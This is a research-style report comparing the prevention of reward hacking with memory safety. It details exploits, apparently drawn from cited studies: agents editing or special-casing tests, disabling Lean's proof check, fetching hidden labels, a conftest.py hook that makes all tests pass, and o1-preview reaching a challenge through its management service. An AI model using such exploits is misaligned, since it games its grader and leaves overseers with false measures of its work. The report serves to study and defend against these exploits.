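# Can reward exploits be eliminated as a class, as memory safety eliminated memory bugs?

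## What is a reward exploit, and what would it mean to remove a whole class of them?

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an artificial intelligence system a high score without accomplishing the task the score is meant to measure. It occurs in training, where scores shape the system, and in testing, where reported scores guide purchases and investment. Software security long had a similar problem. A program in a language such as C can read or overwrite memory it should not access, and for decades engineers fixed the resulting bugs one at a time. Languages such as Rust and Go prevent most of these bugs in advance by enforcing a rule about memory that applies regardless of the program's purpose. Whether reward hacking can be prevented in a similar way depends largely on what one hopes to remove.

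### Scores, environments and graders

An agent, in current usage, is a language model that works through a task in steps, reading something, issuing a command or editing a file, and then reading the result. The software around it, including its files, tools and network access, is the environment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes an environment formally by the observations an agent can receive, the actions it can take, a transition rule that leads from an action to the next observation, and a reward function. In practice the reward function is a set of tests, a script, another model or a person. This report calls all of these graders, because each turns the result of a run into a number. For software tasks, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), test-based graders evaluate only the final state of the code, so how the agent got there doesn't affect the score.

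*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a written instruction, a verifier (its term for the grader) and a reference solution. It calls the verifier hackable if an agent can earn full reward without genuinely satisfying the instruction. This definition depends on the word "genuinely", but no component of the environment computes whether the agent has genuinely satisfied the instruction.

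The same omission is visible in the mathematics of training. In reinforcement learning an agent makes many attempts, and an algorithm then adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Write τ for a single run, π for the agent's current behaviour (a probability distribution over runs) and R(τ) for the grader's score. Training raises the average score

J(π) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from π,

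by following the gradient

∇J(π) = E[R(τ) ∇ log π(τ)].

Each run pushes the model towards repeating that run, in proportion to its score. (Practical algorithms first subtract a baseline, so below-average runs push the model away from repeating them.) The designers care about a different quantity, R\*, which is high only when the agent has done the intended task. R\* appears in neither line, and R is a proxy reward for it. A reward exploit is a run with high R and low R\*.

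*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that act in simulated apps, describes an exploit that arose when the benchmark's grader was used as a reward function in training. On search tasks, the agent learned to stuff its answers with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. These strings overwhelmed the language model that judged the answers, and it passed wrong ones.

In testing, the gap can be large enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to estimate the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. Counting detected cheating as failure gave about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, over twenty times as long. Excluding the runs with detected cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400.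 METR considered none of these figures robust.

### A sorting function and 20 tests

Suppose an agent must write a function that sorts a list of numbers. The grader runs the function on 20 lists, compares each output with the correct one and reports how many match.

One agent notices that it can write to the folder containing the test file. It edits the file so that every comparison succeeds, even if its function doesn't sort anything. Another agent leaves the file alone. The instruction happened to include the 20 lists as examples, so this agent writes a function that stores the 20 answers and looks up the right one. Both agents score 20 out of 20, although the second agent's function would fail on any other list.

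Rewriting the tests is a structural exploit because the agent reads or changes something the designers meant to keep out of its reach. The lookup table is a semantic exploit, which succeeds without crossing any access boundary because the grader checks less than the designers intended. They wanted a sorting function, but the grader checks only whether 20 outputs are correct.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses nearly this arrangement, with 154 hard programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder that held the problem, a solution template, the test cases and the script that runs them, and it could edit all four. On the 145 problems with a clear specification, the three commercial coding agents it compared, all from 2025, rarely used outright exploits. Claude Code special-cased the tests in 2.1% of its submissions and Codex in 0.7%, while Gemini CLI tampered with the test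 file in 0.7%. Agents have more to gain from cheating when they can't pass honestly, and on nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, 22% to 44% of submissions had hardcoded answers.

Claude Code much more often produced solutions in between, at 20.7%, such as a program that computes correct answers for small inputs and returns a fixed value for large ones. The sorting equivalent would sort lists of up to ten numbers and return longer ones unchanged. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, since it might also be seen as a best effort.

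The distinction between structural and semantic exploits is a working one, and researchers draw the line in different places. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) separates "syntactic" from "semantic" hacks, and its syntactic group includes both editing test files and targeting specific test cases. Under that scheme, the lookup table and the rewritten tests would both be syntactic hacks.

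Real exploits also mix the two. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The grader ran separately and rebuilt the whole project from the agent's submission. But the submission turned on a debugging option that disables Lean's central proof check, then offered an invalid term as the proof and earned full reward. The agent used the permitted channel and didn't break into the grader, but its submission changed a setting that only the grader should have controlled. As a result, a clean rebuild no longer meant that a proof existed.

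Another agent in their collection had to group telecom records. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them into the required format. Zheng and colleagues write in one place that this breached no structural boundary, and in another that it began with a failure to keep protected information from the agent. The inconsistency is understandable, since the task allowed network access and forbade only those files. Under the definitions used here, the download is structural because the designers never meant the agent to have the labels. Zheng and colleagues classify each link in a chain of actions rather than the whole run, which seems the right level.

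### Patching, detecting, ruling out

Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) groups defences against memory bugs into four generations: fixing bugs after they surface, making them harder to exploit, searching for them with automated tools, and using languages in which they cannot occur. Defences against reward exploits fall into similar groups.

A patch changes the environment or the grader so that a known exploit no longer earns reward. *Gaia2*'s developers added a check on the style of answers, and in follow-up experiments it stopped the agent from fooling the judge. Patches work less well when an agent can get the same score in many ways. Zhong and colleagues cite a task that asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it in three unrelated ways: by installing empty packages under the right names, by launching a dummy process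 that looked like the display server, and by replacing the command that lists resolutions with a script that printed the expected lines. Checking that the command is the real program blocks only the third.

Patching can still block many exploits. Zhong and colleagues automated it with one model that attacks the grader, another that repairs it, and a solver that confirms that honest solutions still pass. On KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics processors, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which covers command-line work, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The loop ends when the attacker fails three times in a row or the budget of rounds runs out. A task that survives is labelled "robust against the current hacker", which leaves open whether a different attacker could exploit it.

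Detection looks for exploits after they happen and leaves them possible. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, language models read every trial, and people then checked each finding by hand against the commands, the instructions and the grader. Eleven cases still remained borderline. Methods that take less work miss some exploits. Gabor and colleagues withheld some tests from the agents, which would expose a lookup table, but three heuristic solutions by Claude Code passed both the visible and the withheld tests without solving the problem. Language models acting as judges did well on the study's clear-cut cases. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for benchmarks that are secure by design. They object that this sort of monitoring begins only after a hack has happened, costs money on every run and relies on detectors that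 other studies have found easy to fool.

Construction means designing the environment so that a given kind of exploit cannot occur in any run, whether or not anyone has thought of it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of extended programming work, runs the agent's code under a user account that cannot write to the reward file or read the expected outputs, and it ends the agent's processes before computing the score. In the sorting example, this stops the agent from rewriting the tests. No command the agent tries can change the file as long as the operating system enforces its permissions.

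The permission rule does not stop the lookup table, which needs no permission. For optimisation tasks, *Multi-step SWE* therefore generates new inputs at grading time. A sorting task could be graded the same way, by drawing random lists and comparing the program's outputs with those of a trusted sorting routine. But unlike the permission rule, this check requires knowledge of the task. Somebody has to know that the task is sorting, decide what a fair list looks like and have a way to get the right answers. The same benchmark needed a different rule for a task about web page layout. A program could get one layout value right for most elements by always printing the most common setting, so the grader gives credit for an element only if all of its layout values are correct.

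### When the searcher learns

A good patch may be enough to stop an occasional human cheat, but a training process searches differently. If an exploit turns up by accident in one run out of 10,000, the probability that it occurs at least once in 100,000 independent runs is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, which is more than 99.99%. Each occurrence earns a high score, so the gradient above makes the model more likely to repeat it. This can happen without any initial intention to cheat. A single lucky run may still have little effect on the model, and an exploit has no advantage where honest work scores equally well, so the pressure is greatest on tasks that the agent cannot yet do.

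A modest number of failed attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety. KernelBench reports speedup as the running time of a reference program divided by that of the agent's program. An attacking model with access to the grader's source code slowed down the reference and obtained a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Zhong and colleagues found that no attacker discovered this exploit in 49 attempts without the source code, although the exploit did not strictly require it. A designer who had run only those 49 attempts would have seen no sign of the flaw.

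Patching an exploit changes this search but does not end it. Training then reinforces whatever scores best, which may be honest work or another exploit. Detection has a related weakness when flagged runs lose their reward, because training reinforces unflagged runs, including exploits that the detector missed. Only a construction gives a guarantee that does not weaken as attempts increase.

### Where the comparison with memory safety comes from

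Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) compare AI safety with the history of computer security in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* They focus mainly on safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Attackers find a phrasing that gets round this training, developers block that phrasing, and attackers find another, usually with far fewer resources than the defence needs. They describe the same arms race over memory bugs, which they put at about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. By their account, decades of work on securing C and C++ had little success, and the only lasting solutions are to verify the code formally or to write it in a memory-safe language. They conclude that a defender who cannot win the race should build a different environment.

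They compare memory corruption to prompt injection, not to reward hacking. In prompt injection, text from a user overrides a developer's instructions, and both attacks exploit a missing boundary between data and commands. They compare reward hacking to false announcements in internet routing. Network operators tell each other which routes they offer, and a dishonest operator can announce a false route to attract traffic meant for someone else. The remedy is cryptography that makes routes hard to forge, and they conclude that reward hacking also needs some kind of verification. Their example of reward hacking is OpenAI's o1-preview in a hacking contest. When the challenge failed to start, the model scanned the network, found the service that manages such challenges, and started the challenge.

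Applying the memory-safety remedy to reward exploits therefore goes beyond their paper, and the routing analogy supports only part of it. Authentication helps against a forged test result, as it does against a forged route, but not against the lookup table, whose 20 correct outputs are authentic. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* itself notes the obstacle in its closing discussion: the theorems one would most like to prove concern things that are hard to formalise, including human intentions.

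### The question

An invariant is a condition that holds in every state a system can reach. It is class-eliminating if enforcing it makes every exploit of a given kind impossible, without anyone having to find the exploits one by one. The question is whether enforcing some invariant that can be stated once for all tasks would remove all or a large part of the gap between the score and the intended task.

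Removing a whole class of exploits requires one property that works for every task. This is a much stronger claim than that each task has some adequate grader, if a careful enough person writes it. The property may refer to parts of an environment by their role, such as "the grader's files" or "the agent's declared output", even though somebody must specify which files those are for each task. It may not include requirements specific to one task, such as that the output be a sorted list. It must also leave honest work possible, because an environment that scores every run zero contains no exploits either. Zheng and colleagues require in their checks that at least one honest route to a solution remain open.

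"A large part" is enough because memory safety was never meant to remove every bug. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that memory-safe languages do not prevent logic errors or design flaws, and engineers adopt them anyway. A property that stopped every agent from rewriting the 20 tests, in any environment and by any route, would be worth having even if it did not prevent the lookup table.

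## How did memory safety remove a class of vulnerabilities?

A running program keeps its data in memory, which is like a long row of numbered cells. When the program needs space, a component called the allocator reserves a block of consecutive cells and returns the number of the first one, called a pointer. In C, a pointer is little more than an integer, so a program can add to it, copy it, or keep it after giving the block back. Most memory bugs come from using a pointer to reach cells outside its block, or to reach the block after the program has given it back.

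### Two bugs in a few cells

Suppose a program reserves memory cells 100 to 103 for a customer's four-digit PIN. Cell 104 belongs to another part of the program and holds 0 for an ordinary customer or 1 for an administrator. The program copies whatever the customer types into memory, one digit per cell, starting at cell 100. A customer types 77771. Van Oorschot (2023), in *Memory Errors and Memory Safety*, explains that C finds item i of an array by adding i to the array's starting address, without checking that the result is still inside the array. Counting starts from zero, so the fifth digit is item 4 and goes to cell 100 + 4 = 104. This is called an out-of-bounds write, and here it makes the customer an administrator.

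A use-after-free bug can occur within a single memory cell. For example, a program reserves cell 200 for a visitor counter and keeps a pointer p = 200. Later it frees the cell for other uses, but p still holds 200. The allocator gives cell 200 to the accounting code, which stores a balance of 500 there. Then a forgotten line of code resets the visitor counter by writing 0 through p, which overwrites the balance.

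The PIN bug breaks spatial safety, which requires every access through a pointer to stay inside the pointer's block. The balance bug breaks temporal safety, which requires that block to still be in use when the access happens. Van Oorschot adds a third category, reading memory that the program has never filled, which can expose data left by earlier code.

If the overwritten cell holds the address where the program will continue, rather than a balance, an attacker can choose which code runs next. Reading out of bounds can be just as serious. In the Heartbleed incident of 2014, a function in the encryption library OpenSSL failed to check the bounds of an array, so attackers could read secrets from unrelated parts of memory.

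In both examples, the damage depends on what happened to be stored in cell 104 or cell 200. Nothing in the code that copies the PIN refers to administrators, so a programmer reviewing it would have no reason to think about them.

### From a list of errors to a principle

*The Meaning of Memory Safety* (Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce, 2017) gives two reasons not to define memory safety as the absence of a list of errors, such as out-of-bounds access and use after free. First, people disagree about what belongs on the list, since many working C programs rely on pointer arithmetic that the C standard leaves undefined. Second, the security problem is what an error can lead to, rather than the error itself. When a Java program tries to read past the end of an array, the outcome is predictable. In C, it depends on where the compiler and the allocator placed data in memory, and attackers can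 exploit that.

Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues instead start from what a programmer may safely conclude. Suppose a program contains a JPEG decoder and an object that represents a window on the screen, and the decoder has no pointer to the window. In a memory-safe language, the programmer can conclude that the decoder won't affect the window without reading the decoder's code. They call this local reasoning. In their account, a language is memory safe when code can neither change nor depend on the contents of memory it cannot reach. Code can reach a block of memory if a chain of pointers leads to it from the variables the code uses.

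They prove this for a small language in which a pointer is a pair (i, n), where i identifies a block of memory and n is a position within it. Adding to a pointer changes n but not i. Every new block gets an identifier that occurs nowhere else in the program's state, and programs can't inspect or invent identifiers. Any access to a position that doesn't exist stops the program with an error.

In this language, the PIN program tries to write its fifth digit to (A, 4). Block A has only positions 0 to 3, so the program stops. The administrator flag is at (B, 0), and adding to a pointer in block A can never produce a pointer in block B. In the other example, the forgotten pointer is (C, 0), while the balance is in a new block, D, even if D occupies the same physical cell that C once did. Writing through (C, 0) also stops the program.

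### Noninterference in symbols

Split the program's state into s, which contains everything that a piece of code c can reach, and r, which contains everything else. No pointer in s leads into r. Write ⟦c⟧(s ∪ r) for the result of running c on the whole state, and consider two versions of the unreachable part, r₁ and r₂. The theorem leaves three possibilities. Both runs continue forever, or both stop with an error, or both finish with

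⟦c⟧(s ∪ r₁) = s′ ∪ r₁ and ⟦c⟧(s ∪ r₂) = s′ ∪ r₂.

(The full statement also allows block identifiers to differ between the two runs, and it guarantees that s′ still contains no pointer into the unreachable part.)

Each r is unchanged after its run, so the code has not altered memory it cannot reach, a property security researchers call integrity. Both runs produce the same s′, so the result does not depend on what that memory contains. This property is called secrecy. Together, integrity and secrecy make up noninterference, an older idea in computer security that changes in one part of a system have no effect on another part. If r₁ contains an administrator flag of 0 and r₂ a flag of 1, the JPEG decoder behaves identically in both cases and leaves the flag unchanged.

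The theorem holds for every c, including buggy and deliberately hostile code, because its proof doesn't assume that the code is correct or that its author means well. Separation logic, a method for proving particular programs correct, has a similar result called the frame rule. *Uniqueness is Separation* (2026) explains that once someone has verified a program on a small piece of memory, the program can run in a larger memory without changing the unrelated parts or being affected by them. But the frame rule requires a proof, for each program, that the program makes no bad access. The theorem of Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues requires no such proof, though it does require a stricter separation. The frame rule allows a pointer from s into r if the proof shows that the code never uses it, whereas their theorem allows no such pointer.

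Noninterference does not restrict what the code does with memory it can reach, so an image decoder that turns every photograph green still satisfies the theorem.

Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, no real system has the property. Memory is finite, so code can learn something about the rest of the program when an allocation fails. It can also learn something by measuring time. Some languages reveal a pointer's numerical address, which may carry information about other parts of the program. For that last case, they prove a weaker theorem that guarantees integrity but not secrecy. They warn against relying too much on the distinction, because code that learns a password can then use it to change data.

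### The dispute over definitions

Hansen, Larsen and Askarov (2025), in *The downgrading semantics of memory safety*, also link memory safety to noninterference, but they use a language closer to C, in which pointers are plain integers. They treat the allocator's choices as the secret. A safe program should behave the same way whichever addresses the allocator picks, so a program that reserves 128 bytes and prints the address fails this test. Applied strictly, the requirement would also rule out checking whether the allocator has run out of memory, which is good practice. They therefore allow the allocator's choices to affect the program in two ways, through allocation failures that the program checks for and through explicit conversions of pointers into integers.

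Researchers call such deliberate exceptions to noninterference downgrading, and most useful systems need some. A login page has to reveal whether a password is right. A sealed auction has to tell bidders that their bid is too low, which reveals something about the highest bid so far. It is hard to permit these leaks without also permitting others. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) presents a framework that covers noninterference and several of its relaxations, and shows that a practical type system can enforce them. The framework lets designers analyse a system under a strong attacker by considering a weak one that can only interact with the permitted exceptions.

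Jung (2025), in *There is no memory safety without thread safety*, thinks that memory safety is too narrow a category to be useful. He argues that people want a guarantee that a program can never do something its language leaves undefined. His example is in Go, which the popular introduction *What is memory safety and why does it matter?* lists as memory-safe. Go stores certain values as two pointers, one to the data and one to the routines for that type of data. If one thread replaces the value while another is reading it, the second thread may get the old data with the new routines. Jung's program uses this mismatch to make Go treat the number 42 as an address, which crashes the program. Java also allows such simultaneous access, but the reading thread gets at worst an outdated value.

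Go's developers already knew about the hole, which Cox (2010) had described fifteen years earlier in *Off to the Races*. Whether Go still counts as memory safe depends on what the definition is for. In *Defining the memory safe problem*, Gaynor calls a language unsafe only if it permits memory bugs by default and its programs have more security problems in practice as a result. Jung wants a definition based on what can be proved about a language, and he thinks not much can be proved about Go.

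matklad (2025), in *Memory Safety Is …*, objects that most definitions describe the wrong kind of thing. One could publish a new standard for C in which every undefined operation counts as an error that stops the program. On paper the language would be safe, but nobody's software would have changed. Safety therefore belongs to an implementation, such as a compiler. An implementation is safe if everything a compiled program can do is something the language permits, or else a crash. By this definition a compiler whose programs always crash immediately is safe, and matklad accepts that consequence. The 2017 definition seems to matklad stronger than necessary, since it excludes JavaScript, where code can reach any global variable by looking up its name.

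Ordinary C compilers fail all of these definitions, none of which refers to what a program is for. Engineers began using memory-safety techniques without waiting for an agreed definition. In *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) complain that the industry still has no shared vocabulary for stating memory-safety requirements, although several reliable techniques are already in use.

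### Types, checks and hardware

Some of the enforcement happens before a program runs. Rust's compiler tracks which part of the program owns each value and rejects any program that might use a value after its owner has released it. The forgotten pointer to the visitor counter would produce a compiler error.

Other bad accesses can be detected only when the program runs. For example, a compiler cannot know in advance which array position a user will supply. Safe languages therefore check the position before such an access and stop the operation if it is out of range. Many of them prevent use after free with a garbage collector, which frees only memory blocks that no pointer reaches any more. As van Oorschot notes, garbage collection takes processor time and causes unpredictable pauses, so it is poorly suited to some systems.

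Hardware can also check memory accesses. In CHERI, a processor design, each pointer carries the limits of its memory block in a form that software cannot forge, and the processor checks every access against those limits. This also protects programs written in C and C++. Developers can also prove mathematically that a particular piece of code is safe, as the seL4 team did for its operating-system kernel.

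Watson and colleagues contrast these techniques with defences that depend on chance. Some systems attach a small tag to each block of memory and each pointer, and refuse an access if the tags differ. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues mention designs with only 16 tags. If the system assigns these at random, a stray pointer's tag matches one time in 16. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (15/16)^50, or about 96%. Watson and colleagues report that despite auditing, automated bug-finding and defences of this sort, the rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities stayed roughly constant for over two decades.

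### Undecidable, and enforced anyway

Memory safety is undecidable, meaning that no compiler can correctly determine for every program whether it is memory safe. Suppose a program P makes no bad accesses, and we add a line at the end that writes outside an array. The new program makes a bad access if and only if P finishes. A checker that always answered correctly would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Alan Turing's 1936 work established that no procedure can do this for all programs.

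Rust's compiler accepts only programs that satisfy a condition it can check and that guarantees safety. The condition is stricter than safety itself, so the compiler also rejects some safe programs. For example, it rejects a program that frees a value and then uses it only if some number is both even and odd, even though that use can never happen. This rules out a few harmless programs, which programmers can usually write another way. *Comprehensive Memory Safety Validation* (Huang, Payer and colleagues, 2024) presents a similarly cautious method for existing code, which identifies data whose accesses are provably safe and protects that data from errors elsewhere in the program.

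Checking at run time avoids the problem in another way. A safe implementation runs P normally and stops it just before its first bad access, so nobody has to know beforehand whether P will make one. Safe programs run as before, apart from the time the checks take.

Undecidability alone therefore doesn't prevent anyone from eliminating a class of bugs. Similarly, even if no procedure could recognise every reward exploit, some stricter condition might still exclude them all. The hard part would be finding one that doesn't also exclude most honest work.

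### A shorter success in databases

Many websites look up records with SQL, a language for querying databases. A careless programmer builds the query by joining pieces of text:

SELECT \* FROM users WHERE name = '[what the visitor typed]'

In SQL injection, an attacker enters text that changes a database query. If a website looks up records by name, entering `Smith` returns the record for Smith, but entering `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every record. For a long time programmers tried to stop these attacks by searching the input for suspicious characters, which requires them to think of every trick.

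A parameterised query removes the problem. The program first sends the query with a placeholder, as in `WHERE name = ?`, and the database works out the structure of the command. The visitor's text arrives separately and can only fill the placeholder. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a user with that exact name and finds none.

The property behind this is that input never changes the structure of a query, and it applies equally to a bank and a library catalogue. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology policy, likewise traces memory-safety problems partly to the lack of a strict separation between code and data. (Prompt injection exploits the same gap.)

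The guarantee also has limits. Placeholders can stand for values but not for table or column names, so some programs still join text for those. Programmers can also forget to use placeholders, unless their library accepts only text written into the program itself as queries. And a parameterised query will still return another customer's account if the program never checks who is asking, which is a flaw in access control.

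### The record

According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, Matt Miller of Microsoft reported in 2019 that memory-safety issues made up around 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed through security updates in each year from 2006 to 2018. Watson and colleagues put the share at about two thirds of critical vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser.

Android is the best-documented case. Its memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Writing for Google, Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety vulnerabilities made up less than 20% of Android's total for the first time in 2025. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and found it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with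 a historical figure of close to 1,000 per million for C and C++.

One vulnerability is weak evidence for a rate, and the Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. The comparison also comes from Google, which chose to use Rust. But the gap is so wide that it would remain large despite considerable error. If Google had missed five more vulnerabilities in its Rust code, the density would be 1.2 per million lines, still more than 800 times lower.

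Google achieved this without rewriting Android, mostly by writing new code in memory-safe languages (MSLs). Vander Stoep's *A practical guide to transitioning to MSLs* (2025) recommends the same approach to others. Rewriting all existing code would hardly be possible. The extended version of the article by Watson and colleagues cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost about $1 trillion, and the world has several billion lines of C and C++. Google does replace old components where the risk is high. Google's *Bringing Rust to Pixel Baseband* (2026) describes a Rust component in the Pixel 10 phone's modem that interprets replies from the internet's domain name system (DNS).

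The burden of using Rust was tolerable, at least at Google. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that Google's engineers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes.

### What remains

Old code still contains memory bugs. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) describes a flaw in C++ code that makes preview images from videos and photographs. The flaw was an out-of-bounds write, like the bug with the PIN, and an attacker could exploit it without the user touching the phone. The file containing it has a copyright date of 2017. Google fixed the flaw in November 2026, but about 43.6% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix.

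Safe languages also allow some operations that the compiler cannot check. In Rust, programmers can use them inside blocks of code marked as unsafe. An operating system needs these operations, for example to control hardware. Vander Stoep puts such blocks at about 4% of Android's Rust code. The one near miss, an overflow in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, came from unsafe Rust. It would not have been exploitable on most devices, because Android's allocator places inaccessible regions around large blocks of memory, and the overflow would have hit one and crashed the program.

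Memory safety also depends on the software that enforces it, and a guarantee for one layer of software may not hold for another. A compiler bug can produce an unsafe program from safe source code. Watson and colleagues point out that the software that runs Java, JavaScript and Python programs is often written largely in C and C++. This matters a great deal for web browsers, which constantly run JavaScript from untrusted sources. In *Some thoughts on memory safety*, pacibsp describes the reverse situation, where a C program running inside a virtual machine may corrupt its own memory while the virtual machine stays intact.

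Finally, memory safety does not prevent logic errors, as *Data Races and Race Conditions*, a chapter of Rust's documentation, acknowledges. For example, a sorting function that mistakenly returns its list in reverse order can still be memory safe.

### Six conditions

Memory safety and parameterised queries have enough in common to suggest a test for whether other techniques could eliminate a class of vulnerabilities. Security textbooks contain no standard list of criteria for this, and other readers might draw different ones from the same history.

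1. One can state the property without knowing what the program is for. "Every access stays inside its block" means the same in a game and in a pacemaker.
2. A machine enforces it. C programmers always knew that they should stay within their arrays, and van Oorschot's examples show how little that helped.
3. It holds for hostile code. Otherwise an attacker, or a training process that rewards whatever scores well, can look for the programs that the guarantee doesn't cover.
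4. Every exploit in the class has to violate it. An attacker cannot overflow a buffer while staying inside it. Here one must describe the class independently of the property, or the condition is empty.
5. Honest programs remain possible at a tolerable cost. The compiler whose programs always crash fails here, although it meets matklad's definition of safety.
6. The guarantee rests on a small trusted base, meaning the components that must work correctly for it to hold. Rust's includes the compiler and the unsafe blocks, which leaves reviewers with 4% of Android's Rust code to examine most closely instead of all of it.

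These conditions can be met to different degrees, and memory safety itself meets some of them only partly. The trusted base of a JavaScript engine is not small. Garbage collection had too much overhead for many systems, and Rust later offered them an alternative.

A property can meet all six and still be useless, because any invariant removes its own violations, whether or not they matter. A rule that no program may write to cell 104 would eliminate writes to that cell, but attackers have no particular need of it. Memory safety mattered because the class of bugs it removed accounted for roughly two thirds of the serious vulnerabilities. People learned this by counting vulnerabilities and could not have proved it with a theorem.

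Counting the vulnerabilities removed understates the benefit of memory safety. Vander Stoep notes that attackers combine memory bugs to get past other defences, so removing them makes the rest of a system's security more effective. CHERIoT's *I do not care about memory safety* (2025), by an engineer who has spent over a decade on memory-safe hardware, puts less weight on the 70% figure. It compares memory safety to addition, because if addition didn't work, programmers could not reason about anything else in a program.

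## Can one invariant protect the path from the agent to its score?

A memory-safe language stops a JPEG decoder from reading or changing a window that it has no pointer to. In an evaluation, the agent takes the decoder's place and the grader takes the window's. The agent should be unable to change how the grader works (integrity) or learn the hidden answers during its run (secrecy). Each requirement can be written in one line of symbols, without referring to the task.

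### Integrity and secrecy for a grader

A run leaves two things behind. One is the handoff h, the declared output that the agent may pass to the grader. The other, w, is everything else the agent did to its surroundings, such as edited files, installed packages and processes that are still running. Write k for the grader's private material, including hidden tests and their answers, and S(h, w, k) for the score. Integrity requires

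S(h, w₁, k) = S(h, w₂, k) for all h, w₁, w₂ and k.

Two runs that hand over the same output get the same score, whatever else the agents did.

Now write O(a, k) for everything that agent a observes during a run, from file contents to error messages, when the grader's private material is k. Secrecy requires

O(a, k₁) = O(a, k₂) for all a, k₁ and k₂.

Swapping the hidden answers for different ones changes nothing that the agent sees before it submits. (Where chance plays a part, as with a grader that measures running time, the conditions compare probabilities instead of single results.)

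An agent that sees the same things under k₁ and k₂ acts the same way under both, so it hands over the same h. If both conditions hold, the agent has to choose h without knowing k, and it can influence the score only through that choice.

In the sorting example, h is the file containing the sorting function. Suppose two agents submit the same function, which returns every list unchanged. One of the 20 test lists is already in order, so the function deserves 1 out of 20. But one agent has also edited the test file and scores 20. The same h has produced two different scores, so integrity fails. If the grader copies only the function to a clean machine and runs its own tests there, both agents score 1.

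Suppose the instructions no longer include the 20 lists, but the agent can open the test file. Secrecy fails because an agent that opens the file would see different numbers if the designers replaced the lists. Keeping the file off the agent's machine fixes this.

In the original example, the instructions included the lists, so the lists were never part of k. The agent with the lookup table satisfies both conditions and still scores 20.

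Neither condition implies the other. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) enforced them separately and then together on three machine-learning tasks. Their scripted attacker tried both to alter the evaluation script and to read the test data during training. Scoring with a clean copy of the script stopped all the tampering and none of the leaks. Blocking the test data did the reverse. With both defences in place, neither attack succeeded in any of 240 runs. This result is weaker than it sounds because the runs repeat the same few scripts and the study excluded attacks on the operating system.

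### Why one channel has to stay open

Full noninterference would be stricter, requiring that nothing the agent does affect the score. Every agent would then get the same score, and the evaluation would measure nothing. The score has to depend on both the submission and the hidden answers.

Grading therefore needs downgrading, a deliberate exception to the rules on information flow, like the one that lets a login page reveal whether a password is right. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) distinguishes two forms: declassification, which releases secret information, and endorsement, which treats information as more trustworthy than its source. A grader does both when it accepts a submission from an untrusted agent and returns a score.

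Even with such exceptions, we can ask how much they allow. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) uses "attacker impact" to mean an attacker's influence on trusted parts of a system. In an evaluation that satisfies integrity, this impact depends on what h can be. The agent can produce at most four different scores if h is one of four multiple-choice answers, but there is no comparable limit if h is a folder of code that the grader runs.

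### When the output contains instructions

SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, has an agent write a patch for a real bug reported in a software project. The grader applies the patch inside a container, an isolated software environment. It then restores the test files listed for the task, so an agent gains nothing by editing those, and runs the project's tests.

Wang and colleagues describe how an agent can get round this by adding a file. The tests run under pytest, which automatically loads any file named `conftest.py` in the project's main folder so that programmers can adjust how pytest behaves. The grader doesn't remove new files, so a `conftest.py` in the patch stays in place. Nine lines are enough to install a hook that changes the outcome of every test to a pass.

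This exploit satisfies the integrity condition above, because the patch is the declared output and two agents who submit the same patch get the same score. But the patch contains both the work being graded and instructions to the grader. SQL injection has the same structure, since a visitor's text that was supposed to be a name becomes part of the command. Wang and colleagues list several related flaws, including graders that execute whatever the agent submits and graders that accept test results from a place the agent can influence. They found that when the agent and the grader share a process, fixes were easy to bypass, and they conclude that this design has to be replaced.

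The obvious remedy is to pass fewer of the agent's files to the grader. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They run a known correct solution, note which files it changes, and copy only those locations to a fresh machine for grading. The first list of locations is broad. In a task about Astropy, an astronomy library, it included the whole project folder, so an agent could still submit tests that replaced the real ones. A fixer model then cut the list to the one file that needed changing and added its own tests.

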